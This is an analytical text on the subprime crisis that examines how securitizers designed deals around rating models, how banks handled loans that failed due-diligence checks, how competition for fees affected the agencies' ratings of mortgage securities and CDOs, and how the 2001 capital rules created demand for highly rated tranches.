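Ashcraft and Schuermann compare two ways of financing the same pool. In both, overcollateralization makes up the bottom 5 percent, AAA investors receive 0.40 percentage points above the market rate, and BBB investors receive 4 points above it. If the AAA tranche is 75 percent of the pool and the BBB tranche is 20 percent, the extra interest costs 1.10 percent of the pool a year (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 4.00). If the rating agency allows 80 percent AAA and 15 percent BBB instead, the cost falls to 0.92 percent, which saves about $1.6 million a year on a pool the size of New Century's. The saving adds to the excess spread, so the securitizer can keep it by holding Class X, sell Class X for more, or offer lenders a higher price for their next loans.

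These interest rates are hypothetical and exaggerate what Goldman could have gained. In the actual deal, the middle BBB class paid only 1 percentage point above the market rate, and the riskiest AAA class paid 0.24 points above it. Moving 5 percent of the pool from the BBB class to the AAA class would have saved about $335,000 a year. A thinner cushion still saved money, but by 2006 BBB debt had become cheap to issue because CDOs were competing to buy it.

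### Working backwards from the model

An agency rated a deal in two steps. It first estimated a distribution of possible losses on the pool from the features of each loan and a range of economic scenarios. To earn a rating that the agency associated with a default probability of *p*, a tranche needed enough protection, *C*, that the chance of losses exceeding *C* was *p*. The agency then simulated the deal's cash flows to see how much of *C* the excess spread would provide, and subordination had to provide the rest.

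In an example from Moody's, the AAA tranche of a subprime pool needs protection of 22.5 percent. Excess spread provides 9.25 points of this, which leaves 13.25 for subordination. The BBB tranche needs 8.5 percent, and excess spread provides all of it, so the tranche needs no subordination. The ratings therefore depend heavily on the assumptions about excess spread. Borrowers who refinance stop paying interest to the trust, and early losses use up money that the model may have included as protection against later losses.

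Agencies published much of their method, so a securitizer could calculate roughly how each change to a pool would affect the protection its AAA tranche needed. In a sample pool that Moody's published, made up of borrowers with good credit, the AAA tranche needed protection of 3.17 percent. Raising every loan-to-value ratio by five points increased this to 4.28 percent. Switching every loan to "alternative" documentation, a looser form of proof of income, increased it only to 3.35 percent, and raising every credit score by 20 points reduced it to 3.02 percent. If the last two effects roughly add up, a securitizer could accept weaker proof of income throughout the pool, choose borrowers with slightly higher scores, and need almost the same protection. This swap was attractive if the loans with less documentation paid more interest, but it was also risky because default models made larger errors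 on low-documentation loans, as Rajan and colleagues found.

New Century's pool had some of the features such swaps would produce. About a sixth of its borrowers had credit scores above 660. They tended to have much larger loans, higher loan-to-value ratios and less proof of income than the rest, and were less likely to live in the house. Ashcraft and Schuermann suspect that many were speculators hoping to resell at a profit. But this doesn't prove that anyone designed the pool around the model, since lenders ordinarily require less of borrowers with good credit records.

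Averages can hide weak loans too. Suppose that 20 percent of borrowers with a credit score of 576 default, 10 percent of those with 626 and 5 percent of those with 676. A pool split evenly between 576s and 676s has the same average score as a pool of 626s, but a default rate of 12.5 percent instead of 10 percent. An investor who read only the prospectus summary would miss the difference. An agency that models each loan separately should catch it, but its model can still underestimate the risk of loans that combine several weaknesses if its data contain few such loans. Most agencies said they relied partly on loan records from 1992 to 2000.

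Securitizers could not reproduce a rating exactly from the published criteria, because the agencies revealed little about how local economic conditions entered their calculations. This limited how precisely securitizers could work backwards from a desired rating. Ashcraft and Schuermann claim that lenders exploited the models, which is plausible given how the models worked, but they don't measure how often this happened.

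### What the loan checks found

Securitizers had a chance to catch weak loans before pooling them. They or an outside firm checked a sample of the loans on offer against the lender's own rules and the law, and returned those that failed. Clayton Holdings did much of this work, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission obtained the company's records for January 2006 to June 2007.

Clayton failed 28 percent of the loans it checked. The banks accepted 39 percent of these failed loans anyway, or 11 percent of all the loans in the samples. HuffPost reports that Clayton failed 255,802 of about 911,000 loans and that the banks accepted 100,653 of the failed loans. Clayton also passed loans that broke a rule if something else made up for it, such as a very high income.

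| Bank | Share of checked loans that failed | Share of failed loans the bank accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% |

Comparisons between banks are unreliable because some added their own requirements to the lender's. The industry also made this point in its defence. Vicki Beal, a vice president of Clayton, told the Commission that securitizers had added rules as lenders relaxed theirs, such as asking reviewers whether a borrower's stated income was reasonable. Stricter rules produce more failures and probably more exceptions. Moody's added that a pool with many exceptions to tight rules could be safer than one with no exceptions to loose rules. Clayton also complained that analysts had misread its reports, according to Inside Mortgage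 Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

Keith Johnson, Clayton's president from 2006, was less forgiving and saw "a quality control issue in the factory". He thought banks accepted failed loans to keep the lender's business, because a lender could sell to a competitor if a bank returned too many of its loans. The recorded failure rate may even be too low, though this rests on one person's testimony. In a deposition quoted in *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013), a witness agreed that Clayton supervisors often told reviewers that clients wanted them to approve loans that broke the rules.

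The 39 percent attracted attention, but the size of the samples probably mattered more. Lenders negotiated how much of a pool the buyer could check, and as they gained bargaining power the samples shrank, apparently to as little as 5 percent in the last months of the boom. Suppose a bank checks a random 100 loans out of 1,000. Twenty-eight fail, and the bank accepts 11 of these and returns 17. The 900 loans that nobody checked contain another 252 that would have failed, so 263 of the 983 loans the bank buys are defective, or 27 percent. If the bank had returned all 28 failures, the share would still have been 26 percent. (The unchecked loans would be somewhat better than this if the bank had chosen its sample to catch suspicious ones, as some did.)

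Some lenders also put returned loans into the next pool. The examiner in New Century's bankruptcy described this practice at the company, and a former risk manager at another lender, Fremont, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it resubmitted loans until buyers had returned them three times. If each buyer checks a random tenth of the pool and returns every bad loan it finds, a bad loan has a one in a thousand chance of being returned three times in a row. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the Commission that the definition of a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold", according to the Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*.

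Mostly, only the lender and the securitizer saw the results of the checks, which the securitizer could use to negotiate a lower price for the pool. Many prospectuses stated that the loans met the lender's guidelines or had compensating strengths, even though Clayton had checked only some of them and the banks had accepted many that failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such disclosures, did not review the supplements that described each deal. Johnson also offered Clayton's data to the rating agencies. He said they thought the data was "great" but did not want it, presumably because using it would have lowered ratings and lost the agencies business.

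Investors had 26 promises from New Century about the loans, and the right to make it buy back any loan that didn't meet them. By August 2007, four months after going bankrupt, New Century had bought back one loan from the trust, worth $184,956.

### A buyer for the BBB tranches

AAA tranches sold easily, but BBB tranches, which were thin and close to the bottom, did not. In the New Century deal, the middle BBB class began to lose money once losses beyond the excess spread reached 3.90 percent of the pool, and had nothing left at 5.15 percent. An investor had to know the loans well to judge whether an extra point of interest was enough for the risk. Joe Donovan, a banker at Credit Suisse, told a conference that his industry had recommended these securities to investors and "nobody stepped up", so "we created the investor". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes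 how CDOs came to buy "virtually all" of the BBB tranches.

A CDO could afford to buy BBB tranches because it financed most of the purchase with AAA debt of its own. As a hypothetical example, suppose a CDO buys $100 million of BBB tranches that pay 1.5 percentage points above the market rate, and finances $80 million of the purchase with AAA debt that pays 0.4 points above it. Each year, the CDO receives $1.5 million above the market rate and pays $320,000 of that to its AAA investors. The remaining $1.18 million is available for fees and for investors in its junior tranches.

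The agencies allowed so much AAA debt because they thought the default correlation between BBB tranches was low. But pooling several thousand mortgages already averages out most individual misfortunes, such as divorces and illnesses, and leaves the risk that borrowers share. Combining slices of a hundred such pools reduces that shared risk very little, particularly if the pools come from the same places. California and Florida accounted for almost half of New Century's pools.

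In the late 1990s, CDOs began to combine mortgages with aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and mutual-fund fees. When several of these did badly, many in the industry concluded that no manager could be an expert in so many fields, and turned to mortgage securities. CDOs lost much of the variety that had justified pooling, but the rating agencies continued to give them credit for diversification.

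CDO managers also bid high enough to price out traditional investors, who had been more careful. Insurers, for example, had once examined private-label deals closely before guaranteeing or buying them. Mark Adelson, then an analyst at Nomura Securities, described the new buyers as mostly "derivatives folks" rather than mortgage professionals. Wing Chau, who ran two CDO management firms, told the Commission that the consistency of the ratings had lulled investors, including himself, into a sense of comfort.

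A manager who must meet a rating test but earns more from higher-yielding assets has a reason to choose the riskiest securities within each rating. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) looked for this pattern by matching the contents of 528 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 to a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. The securities in CDOs had paid higher interest when issued, so investors already thought them riskier. Their later downgrades were at least twice as severe as those of other securities that had started with the same rating. The difference was still at least 50 percent after controlling for the interest rate and other visible features.

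This is strong evidence that CDOs collected weak securities, but the people who created the CDOs may not have known how weak those securities were. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer consider several explanations, including deliberate exploitation of the ratings, a shortage of good collateral, and sellers taking advantage of uninformed buyers. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the top CDO tranches and lost heavily, which suggests that they trusted the ratings too. An arranger can choose higher-yielding securities within a rating without realizing how much extra risk they carry.

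### When does design become gaming?

Securitizers can reply that designing a deal around a published rating method is no more cheating than using the thinnest beam the building code permits. Much of the New Century deal can be defended this way. Sending repaid principal to the AAA investors first made their debt safer, and the agencies were right to give credit for it.

One way to separate design from gaming is to ask whether the designer would make the same choice if the standard measured risk perfectly. The rule about repaid principal passes this test. Putting a rejected loan into another pool fails, because the lender gains only if the next buyer doesn't look at it. Accepting a slightly higher credit score in place of proof of income is harder to classify, because the same pool could result from either design or gaming. The swap is good-faith design if the securitizer believes the model's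 estimates, and gaming if they make it because the model underestimates the risk.

Disclosure also matters, since a buyer who knows about a weakness can refuse the security or pay less for it. Some sellers were open about weaknesses. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Engel and McCoy, 2007) quotes a 2004 prospectus that gave the underwriting criteria for about a fifth of the loans and stated that criteria for the rest were "generally not available". Investors could buy such deals because they relied on the cushion rather than the loans. Engel and McCoy were severe critics of subprime lending, but in March 2007 they too thought that investors could buy top-rated subprime securities without worrying about losses, even if the pools were full of questionable loans. The exceptions Clayton found were different, because investors didn't know about them and so couldn't take them into account.

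If everyone builds securities to the minimum a rating requires, even honest design leaves little room for error. Ashcraft and Schuermann simulated a deal similar to New Century's in which the BBB tranche just survived losses of 10 percent. At 10.5 percent it defaulted in the seventieth month, and at 14 percent its investors lost everything. A standard that designers follow this closely needs a generous margin or frequent correction. Moody's did raise subordination in subprime deals by about 30 percent over three years, largely because lending standards had declined. But it could allow only for the decline it could see, and the rating agencies did not check individual loans or use Clayton's results.

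## Did competition for fees inflate the ratings?

Securitizers paid the rating agencies' fees, which helps explain the agencies' lack of interest in Clayton's loan checks. Many critics conclude that the agencies sold high ratings. The agencies answer that they gave honest opinions and, like almost everyone else, did not expect house prices to fall so far.

### Who paid for a rating

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors. As Hill explains in *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?*, they began charging issuers when photocopiers and similar technology let subscribers pass the ratings on to people who hadn't paid. By the mid-2000s, issuers supplied roughly 90 percent of the agencies' revenue. Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from structured products, according to Coval and colleagues.

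*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) puts S&P's fee for a typical CDO at about $500,000. The bank arranging the deal proposed a structure, and the agency's analysts gave a preliminary view. A bank that disliked the answer could argue with the analysts, redesign the deal, or pay a small cancellation fee and go to another agency. Investors would not learn of the rating the bank had turned down. The agencies didn't discuss their work with each other, but the bank could tell one what another was prepared to offer. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group that rated mortgage CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one deal. The banker brought in a different agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

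### Shopping and catering

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency honestly applies its standards, by approaching several agencies and using the most favourable rating. This is called rating shopping. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient rival.

Suppose a perfectly informed analyst would allow 80 percent of a pool to be AAA. Real agencies make errors, so each one's honest estimate is equally likely to be 76, 80 or 84 percent. The table shows the average size of the AAA tranche under different arrangements.

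| Arrangement | Average AAA tranche |
|---|---|
| The issuer uses one agency, chosen at random | 80.0% |
| The issuer asks two agencies and uses the more generous one | 81.8% |
| Investors insist on two ratings, and both agencies are honest | 78.2% |
| Investors insist on two ratings, and the stricter agency matches the other | 81.8% |

Shopping is an example of regressional failure, since the issuer picks the highest of several noisy estimates. Investors can protect themselves by requiring two ratings, which makes the stricter agency's opinion decisive, or by finding out how many agencies the issuer approached. Neither precaution works against catering. In the last row, investors see two agencies agree and cannot tell that one of them changed its opinion.

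Giving an issuer the rating it wants earns an agency a fee now but may damage its reputation later. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled this trade-off and predicted that agencies would inflate ratings more in booms, when there are many fees to win and the harm from being found out is small by comparison.

Hill objects that companies also pay for their bond ratings, yet those ratings did not inflate in the same way. Only 6.2 percent of investment-grade corporate debt had the top rating in 2001, down from 25 percent in 1979. She asks why agencies didn't sell AAA ratings to companies if they were willing to sell them.

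Part of the answer may be that shopping for ratings helps an issuer most when the agencies disagree. If their estimates in the example were 79, 80 and 81 percent, asking two of them would gain the issuer less than half a point. A new kind of security with a short history leaves more room for disagreement than the bonds of a large company. A bank also designs a CDO to get a good rating, whereas a company has other aims and can't easily rebuild itself to get a better one. Corporate ratings may also have been inflated by competition. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings became more generous and less informative as Fitch won business from them. Still, Hill's comparison shows that having issuers pay the agencies is not enough by itself to produce ratings as bad as those on subprime securities.

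### Did standards for mortgage securities fall?

The agencies pointed out that they had demanded more protection for subprime deals as the loans got worse. To judge this defence, we need to know how much more protection the worse loans required.

In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, containing 12.1 million loans. They built a simple default model from the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, recent house-price growth and other facts that the agencies also used. To avoid hindsight, they re-estimated the model every six months on data available at the time, and used it to predict each deal's default rate as of the day it was issued. They then measured how much subordination the agencies had required for an AAA rating in each quarter, comparing deals with similar predicted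 defaults, excess spread, insurance and geographic diversification.

The ratings did contain information. Riskier pools needed more subordination, and the model's measures of risk explained over half of the variation in subordination among subprime deals, but only 20 to 30 percent among Alt-A deals.

The agencies tightened their standards until the end of 2004, demanding more subordination each year for a pool of given risk. From early 2005 to mid-2007, the requirement fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. These are large declines, since AAA subordination averaged about 18 and 7 percent over the whole period. Actual subordination barely changed after 2004 even though the loans became much riskier, so an investor looking only at subordination would have seen nothing wrong.

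About half of the decline reflects slower house-price growth, which made defaults more likely. An agency might reasonably ignore a brief slowdown to keep its ratings stable. But Ashcraft and colleagues still found a decline in standards after holding house-price growth constant. Another possibility is that the agencies learned slowly. Loans made from 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults, which could have reassured analysts rating the loans of 2006.

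The timing also fits catering, since standards fell when securitizers were issuing the most deals, around 250 a quarter. But catering doesn't easily explain why standards rose between 2001 and 2004, when the market was already growing quickly. Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about incentives, and the timing alone can't show whether catering lowered standards.

Among each year's deals from 2001 to 2007, those with many low-documentation loans did worse than others with the same subordination and predicted defaults. The agencies could have seen this pattern in public data before the crisis. The rating error matches the errors that Rajan and colleagues found in default models. An honest agency could have made it by trusting the loan file, although securitizers could still have exploited it.

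### Were two ratings better than one?

If issuers were shopping for ratings, investors should have been suspicious of a security with only one, because other agencies may have refused to match it. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 securities that 534 CDOs had bought, most of them backed by mortgages. About 6 percent had a single rating, usually from S&P.

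When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared securities of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more, as the theory predicts. Among AAA securities the difference was 13.8 points. In the raw figures, securities with one rating did better. By January 2008 the agencies had downgraded 13 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of those with two ratings and 22 percent of those with three. But most of the single ratings dated from 2004 and 2005, before the worst loans, and subprime securities were more likely than others to have three ratings.

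Issuers could exploit a weakness in one agency's rating standard. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, so that an airline's failure had no bearing on a hotel chain's. Issuers could therefore get a high rating from S&P with less protection than its rivals required. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P warned that it might downgrade tranches from 18 deals, 14 of which no other agency had rated.

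Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge that shopping of this kind can explain only a small part of what went wrong, because more than 80 percent of the securities they studied had two or three ratings. In the sample that Ashcraft and colleagues used, at least two agencies rated the senior tranches of more than 99 percent of deals.

Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs themselves, 2,790 of them issued from 1997 to 2007 with $1.8 trillion of AAA debt, and got the opposite result. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85 percent of this debt. When both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too. Investors found this agreement reassuring and accepted interest rates 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on deals with both ratings. That added about $1.5 million to the price of a typical deal, or three times the cost of a rating.

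The reassurance was misplaced, because among CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007, those that both agencies had rated did worse. Overall, a CDO's odds of breaching its contract, for example by missing an interest payment, were about a third as high if only one of the two agencies had rated it, after allowing for its type, its year and the interest rate investors had demanded. These breaches are better evidence than downgrades because they don't depend on an agency's opinion.

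The two studies conflict partly because they examined different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the securities inside CDOs, and their data end before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until mid-2010, and found much the same result when they tested only CDOs that held asset-backed securities. Issuers may have shopped for ratings on some of the underlying securities while the agencies catered to them on CDOs. But only about one CDO in nine had a single rating, and banks may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals to reassure buyers. A second rating could then be associated with worse results even if the agency that gave it was honest.

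### Going beyond the model

Better evidence of catering comes from comparing the size of the AAA tranche an agency's model implied with the size its committee approved, which could be larger or smaller. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, made this comparison for 916 CDOs rated by S&P. They found that S&P often allowed more AAA debt than its main model implied, and that these adjustments grew over time. The committee tended to add more AAA debt when the model allowed less. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

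S&P also departed from its own limits on default risk. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the CDOs it rated AAA met its default standard for AA but not the one for AAA. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

Their 2009 draft of the same paper describes the adjustments more fully, and the figures here come from that version. On average, S&P added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a deal that its model would have rated AAA, and 84 percent of adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the AAA tranche averaged 69.4 percent of the deal instead of the model's 42.6 percent, while in the fifth that did best, the model's figure and the committee's were both about 85 percent. The looser default standard added only 2.7 points. The draft estimated that the AAA tranches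 would have been worth 20.1 percent less if S&P had kept to its model and its default standard.

If a model is noisy, its lowest estimates are probably too low and its highest too high, so sensible analysts would adjust both. S&P raised the low estimates but made almost no adjustment to the high ones. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance and other protections couldn't justify the extra AAA debt.

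To see whether competition helped inflate the ratings, Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions that both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. In a single model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by about 10 percent, yet both agencies usually approved the same tranche.

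The adjustments closed part of the gap between the two agencies' models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7 percent more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's adjusted its AAA amount upward by about 3.5 percent. The table compares the main findings with what shopping and catering would each predict.

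| | If issuers only shopped | If agencies catered | What Griffin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs with two AAA ratings | Safer than those with one | No safer | Less safe in 2006 and 2007 |
| An agency's adjustments | Unrelated to its rival's assumptions | Larger when its rival was more lenient | Larger when its rival was more lenient |
| Later downgrades | Unrelated to the adjustments | Worse after large upward adjustments | Worse after large upward adjustments |

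An agency could have an honest reason to move towards a rival's view, because the average of two uncertain estimates is often better than either. S&P's adjustments give this some support, since it seems to have moved towards Moody's view of the collateral whether that view was stricter or more lenient than its own. But if Moody's had known something useful, the adjustments should have made S&P's ratings more accurate. S&P later made deeper downgrades than Moody's to the deals whose collateral it had originally considered riskier than Moody's did, which suggests that it returned to its first opinion once it was no longer competing to rate them.

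S&P had another source of advice within the company. Its ratings team dealt with the banks and decided whether to approve a deal, while a surveillance team monitored the deal afterwards and had less to gain from pleasing anyone. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using surveillance reports from within six months of the rating. The surveillance team's estimate of default correlation was 14.9 percent higher on average. It rated the collateral at least one notch lower in 36.8 percent of deals, and higher in only 9.9 percent. (A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AAA to AA+.)

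The surveillance team was also better at predicting which CDOs would later be downgraded. Griffin and Tang still found a gap between the teams when they looked only at CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets, so later purchases don't explain it. By the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's test, but S&P hadn't downgraded those tranches by the time of the report. However, using the stricter assumptions would have reduced the typical AAA tranche only from 67.5 to 66 percent of the deal, far less than the adjustments described in the 2009 draft.

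### Emails and admissions

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported on the crisis in 2011, obtained many of the rating agencies' internal emails. In one, which Ashcraft and colleagues quote, an S&P employee doubted that the agency was complying with its published criteria, because its approach to structured products was "inherently flexible and subjective". The email supports the finding that committees went beyond the model, but it doesn't show why. Such emails are also easy to cherry-pick. Griffin and Tang note in their draft that the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

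The subcommittee also asked whether the agencies had rushed to issue ratings and collect fees before they began to downgrade hundreds of mortgage securities in July 2007. S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities in the first week of that month, almost as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's issued about 675 in the week from July 5, nearly twice its recent weekly average. Securitizers who feared that the market was about to close would have been in a hurry too, so the rush doesn't prove that the agencies lowered their standards.

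In 2013 the Department of Justice sued S&P, alleging that concern for market share and profits had led it to inflate its ratings. In 2015 S&P settled the suit, along with related claims by states and a California pension fund, for $1.5 billion without admitting that it had broken the law. It signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected its decisions about its rating models, and that it had continued to issue and confirm high ratings while increasingly aware of problems with the loans.

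Moody's settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for almost $864 million in January 2017, also without admitting a violation. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, and had not made the difference generally known. Both companies negotiated their statements. S&P's statement connects its models to its commercial interests, but Moody's could have departed from its published standard for other reasons.

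### Could the analysts have believed their ratings?

Hill doubts that the agencies knowingly sold bad ratings, because doing so would have ruined them within a few years, once investors learned of it and stopped relying on their ratings. For some products, investors insisted on a rating from a particular agency, often S&P, so that agency did not have to fear losing the business. Lawyers who had worked on the deals told Hill that the analysts seemed sincere and often demanded better loans.

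Hill argues instead that the agencies came to believe clever design could turn almost any pool into mostly safe debt. Earlier securitizations had done well, and investment banks were keeping large amounts of the new securities themselves. In this account, the fee gave analysts a "can do" attitude. They saw their job as helping the client reach AAA, and they believed the resulting ratings.

One of Hill's examples shows how hard it is to separate such a belief from catering. In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to a new product that let investors bet on the creditworthiness of hundreds of companies. Fitch, which had not been hired, thought it barely better than junk. Moody's later found a coding error that may have raised the ratings by as much as four notches. It corrected the error but also made two other changes to its method, and new versions of the product still received AAA ratings. It rejected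 a third proposed change because, according to an internal document, "it did not help the rating". The analysts may have considered each change defensible, but they chose which ones to make by how they affected the rating.

Scarce data excuses some rating errors better than others. Nobody had records of how millions of subprime borrowers behaved in a nationwide fall in house prices. But S&P had developed a mortgage model that used more recent defaults and a larger sample of loans. Frank Raiter, the former head of its residential mortgage group, testified that S&P repeatedly delayed the model in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. He thought the new model would have required so much more protection that the riskiest deals might no longer have been profitable. His testimony, which Ashcraft and colleagues cite, is one insider's view, but S&P's later admission about its models makes it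 more credible.

The market's collapse provided a rough test of what agencies do when there are no fees to win. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) points out that issuance of subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and then almost to nothing. S&P could no longer gain subprime business by being generous, and prompt downgrades would have helped its reputation, but its ratings were still much too high.

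Lucas compares the ratings with forecasts by the Swiss bank UBS for the securities in a widely followed subprime index. In April 2008 UBS expected 292 of 400 securities to lose at least some principal, and even more than that eventually did. S&P still rated about a third of those 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. In July UBS expected 257 securities to lose everything, and all of them did. S&P rated 39 of these investment grade. Lucas contributed to UBS's research and chose a forecaster that turned out to be right, but market prices at the time were also very pessimistic.

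He concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to rate the securities accurately. But S&P may have had other reasons to delay downgrades. Downgrading faster would have meant admitting that the original ratings were wrong just as investors were beginning to sue, and S&P still rated other products for the same banks. The episode shows that an agency won't necessarily become accurate when the fees disappear, but the fees may still have affected the original ratings, which S&P gave when it had plenty of business to lose.

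Lucas thinks the fees did lasting damage to S&P's analysis. Issuers wanted high ratings, and so did many investors whose rules or regulators limited what they could buy. Few customers rewarded an agency for judging credit risk well, so over several decades S&P had little reason to stay good at it. If he is right, competition for fees partly caused the weak analysis, which continued after the competition stopped.

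The case that competition inflated ratings is therefore stronger for CDOs than for the mortgage securities that backed them. Researchers can compare a CDO's rating with the model's output and show that an agency departed further from its model in the issuer's favor when its rival was more lenient. For mortgage securities, they can show that standards fell during the busiest years, but slow learning and confidence in house prices could have had the same effect.

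## How did bank capital rules create demand for highly rated securities?

From 2002, American regulators let banks hold less capital against mortgage securities with higher ratings. A bank could therefore gain from an inflated rating, even though investors who trust one usually lose money.

### The arithmetic of risk weights

In 1988, central bankers agreed in Basel that a bank's capital, the funding that absorbs its losses, had to be at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank calculated these by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that represented its risk. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so $100 million of mortgages counted as $50 million and required $4 million of capital.

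At first the weight depended only on the type of asset. Fannie Mae securities had a weight of 20 percent, while private-label MBS had a weight of at least 50 percent, even if they were rated AAA. In November 2001 four federal agencies adopted a rule that tied the weight of a private-label security to its rating. The weights in the table come from the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001).

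| Asset | Risk weight | Capital required for $100 million | Assets that $4 million of capital can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, whatever their rating | 100% | $8 million | $50 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million | $100 million |
| Private-label MBS rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million | $250 million |
| Private-label MBS rated A | 50% | $4 million | $100 million |
| Private-label MBS rated BBB | 100% | $8 million | $50 million |
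| Private-label MBS rated BB | 200% | $16 million | $25 million |
| Unrated first-loss claim on a pool | Dollar for dollar | $100 million | $4 million |

Suppose that, after funding and running costs, mortgages earn a bank 0.6 percent a year and AAA securities earn 0.3 percent. On $100 million, the mortgages earn $600,000, a return of 15 percent on the required $4 million of capital. The securities earn only $300,000, but they require only $1.6 million of capital, so the return is almost 19 percent. A bank with $4 million of capital could hold $250 million of the securities and earn $750,000. However, a loss of 1.6 percent on the securities would use up all its capital, compared with 4 percent on the mortgages.

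Regulators had a sensible reason for the lower weight, since someone else would absorb the first losses. Under the 2001 weights, a bank that held every layer of New Century's deal would need $3.56 million of capital for each $100 million of loans, not much less than the $4 million required for the loans themselves. If it sold every layer rated below AA, it would need only $1.42 million and would still hold 89 percent of the pool, but the buyers of the lower layers would bear losses up to 11.45 percent of the pool. The bank would be safer than if it had kept the whole pool, though whether $1.42 million was enough depended on how accurately the agencies had rated the top layers.

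### How ratings became legal inputs

Some commenters on the proposed rule doubted that regulators should rely on ratings. They objected that the agencies didn't design ratings to set bank capital, and that an agency has a conflict of interest when it is paid by the bank whose capital depends on its rating. The regulators answered in the Federal Register that "investors rely on ratings to make investment decisions", and that this reliance disciplined the agencies and made their ratings credible.

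This reply depends on investors wanting accurate ratings, but the rule gave banks, which were also investors, a reason to want generous ones. Suppose a bank is choosing between $100 million of AAA corporate bonds and $100 million of AAA mortgage securities that pay the same interest. It believes the securities are as likely to default as BBB corporate bonds, which by Fitch's figures have a 3.74 percent chance of defaulting within ten years, compared with 0.19 percent for AAA corporate bonds. If the bank loses half its money in a default, the extra risk costs it about $180,000 a year on average. But the securities need $6.4 million less capital, and if capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, that saves $320,000 a year. The bank does better with the securities, even though it thinks their rating is too high.

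This calculation uses average defaults, so it understates the risk of securities that tend to default together in a bad year. A cautious bank could also hold more capital than the rule required. Still, unlike an ordinary investor, a bank might not mind discovering that a rating is too high.

The regulators took some precautions. They first proposed letting a bank use the highest rating on a traded security, but they required the lowest after commenters warned that the proposal would encourage rating shopping. However, a traded security needed only one rating, and an agency that the issuer had turned down would not have published its rating. The regulators also kept the power to override a rating.

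The regulators were more suspicious of ratings that banks produced themselves. The rule let banks use internal ratings for a few unrated guarantees, but the regulators warned that banks would have an incentive to choose ratings that minimized the capital they had to hold, so they set a minimum risk weight of 100 percent for these guarantees. They set no such minimum for the agencies' ratings, although the same banks were paying for many of them.

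A bank also had to use the new rating when an agency changed it. If an agency downgraded a security from AAA to BB, the capital required for $100 million of it rose from $1.6 million to $16 million. The bank would need the extra capital just when the security was losing value and other banks with similar securities needed more capital too.

The size of the rule's effect on demand is harder to show. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) looked for dates when the growth of CDO issuance changed pace. For American commercial banks, the first was 17 October 2001, about a week before regulators released the final rule. For investment banks, which the rule didn't cover, it was in August 2002. The timing suggests that the rule had an effect, since banks had known about the proposal since 2000. But the method found seven changes of pace in seven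 years, so one may have fallen near the rule's release by chance. Most CDOs also date from 2006 and 2007, long after the rule took effect.

Miller also reports that banks whose subsidiaries had commented on the proposals later increased their share of highly rated tranches by about 6 percentage points more than other banks did. These banks were probably already planning to do more securitization, so the rule may have helped them carry out their plans without prompting them.

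### Guarantees that needed almost no capital

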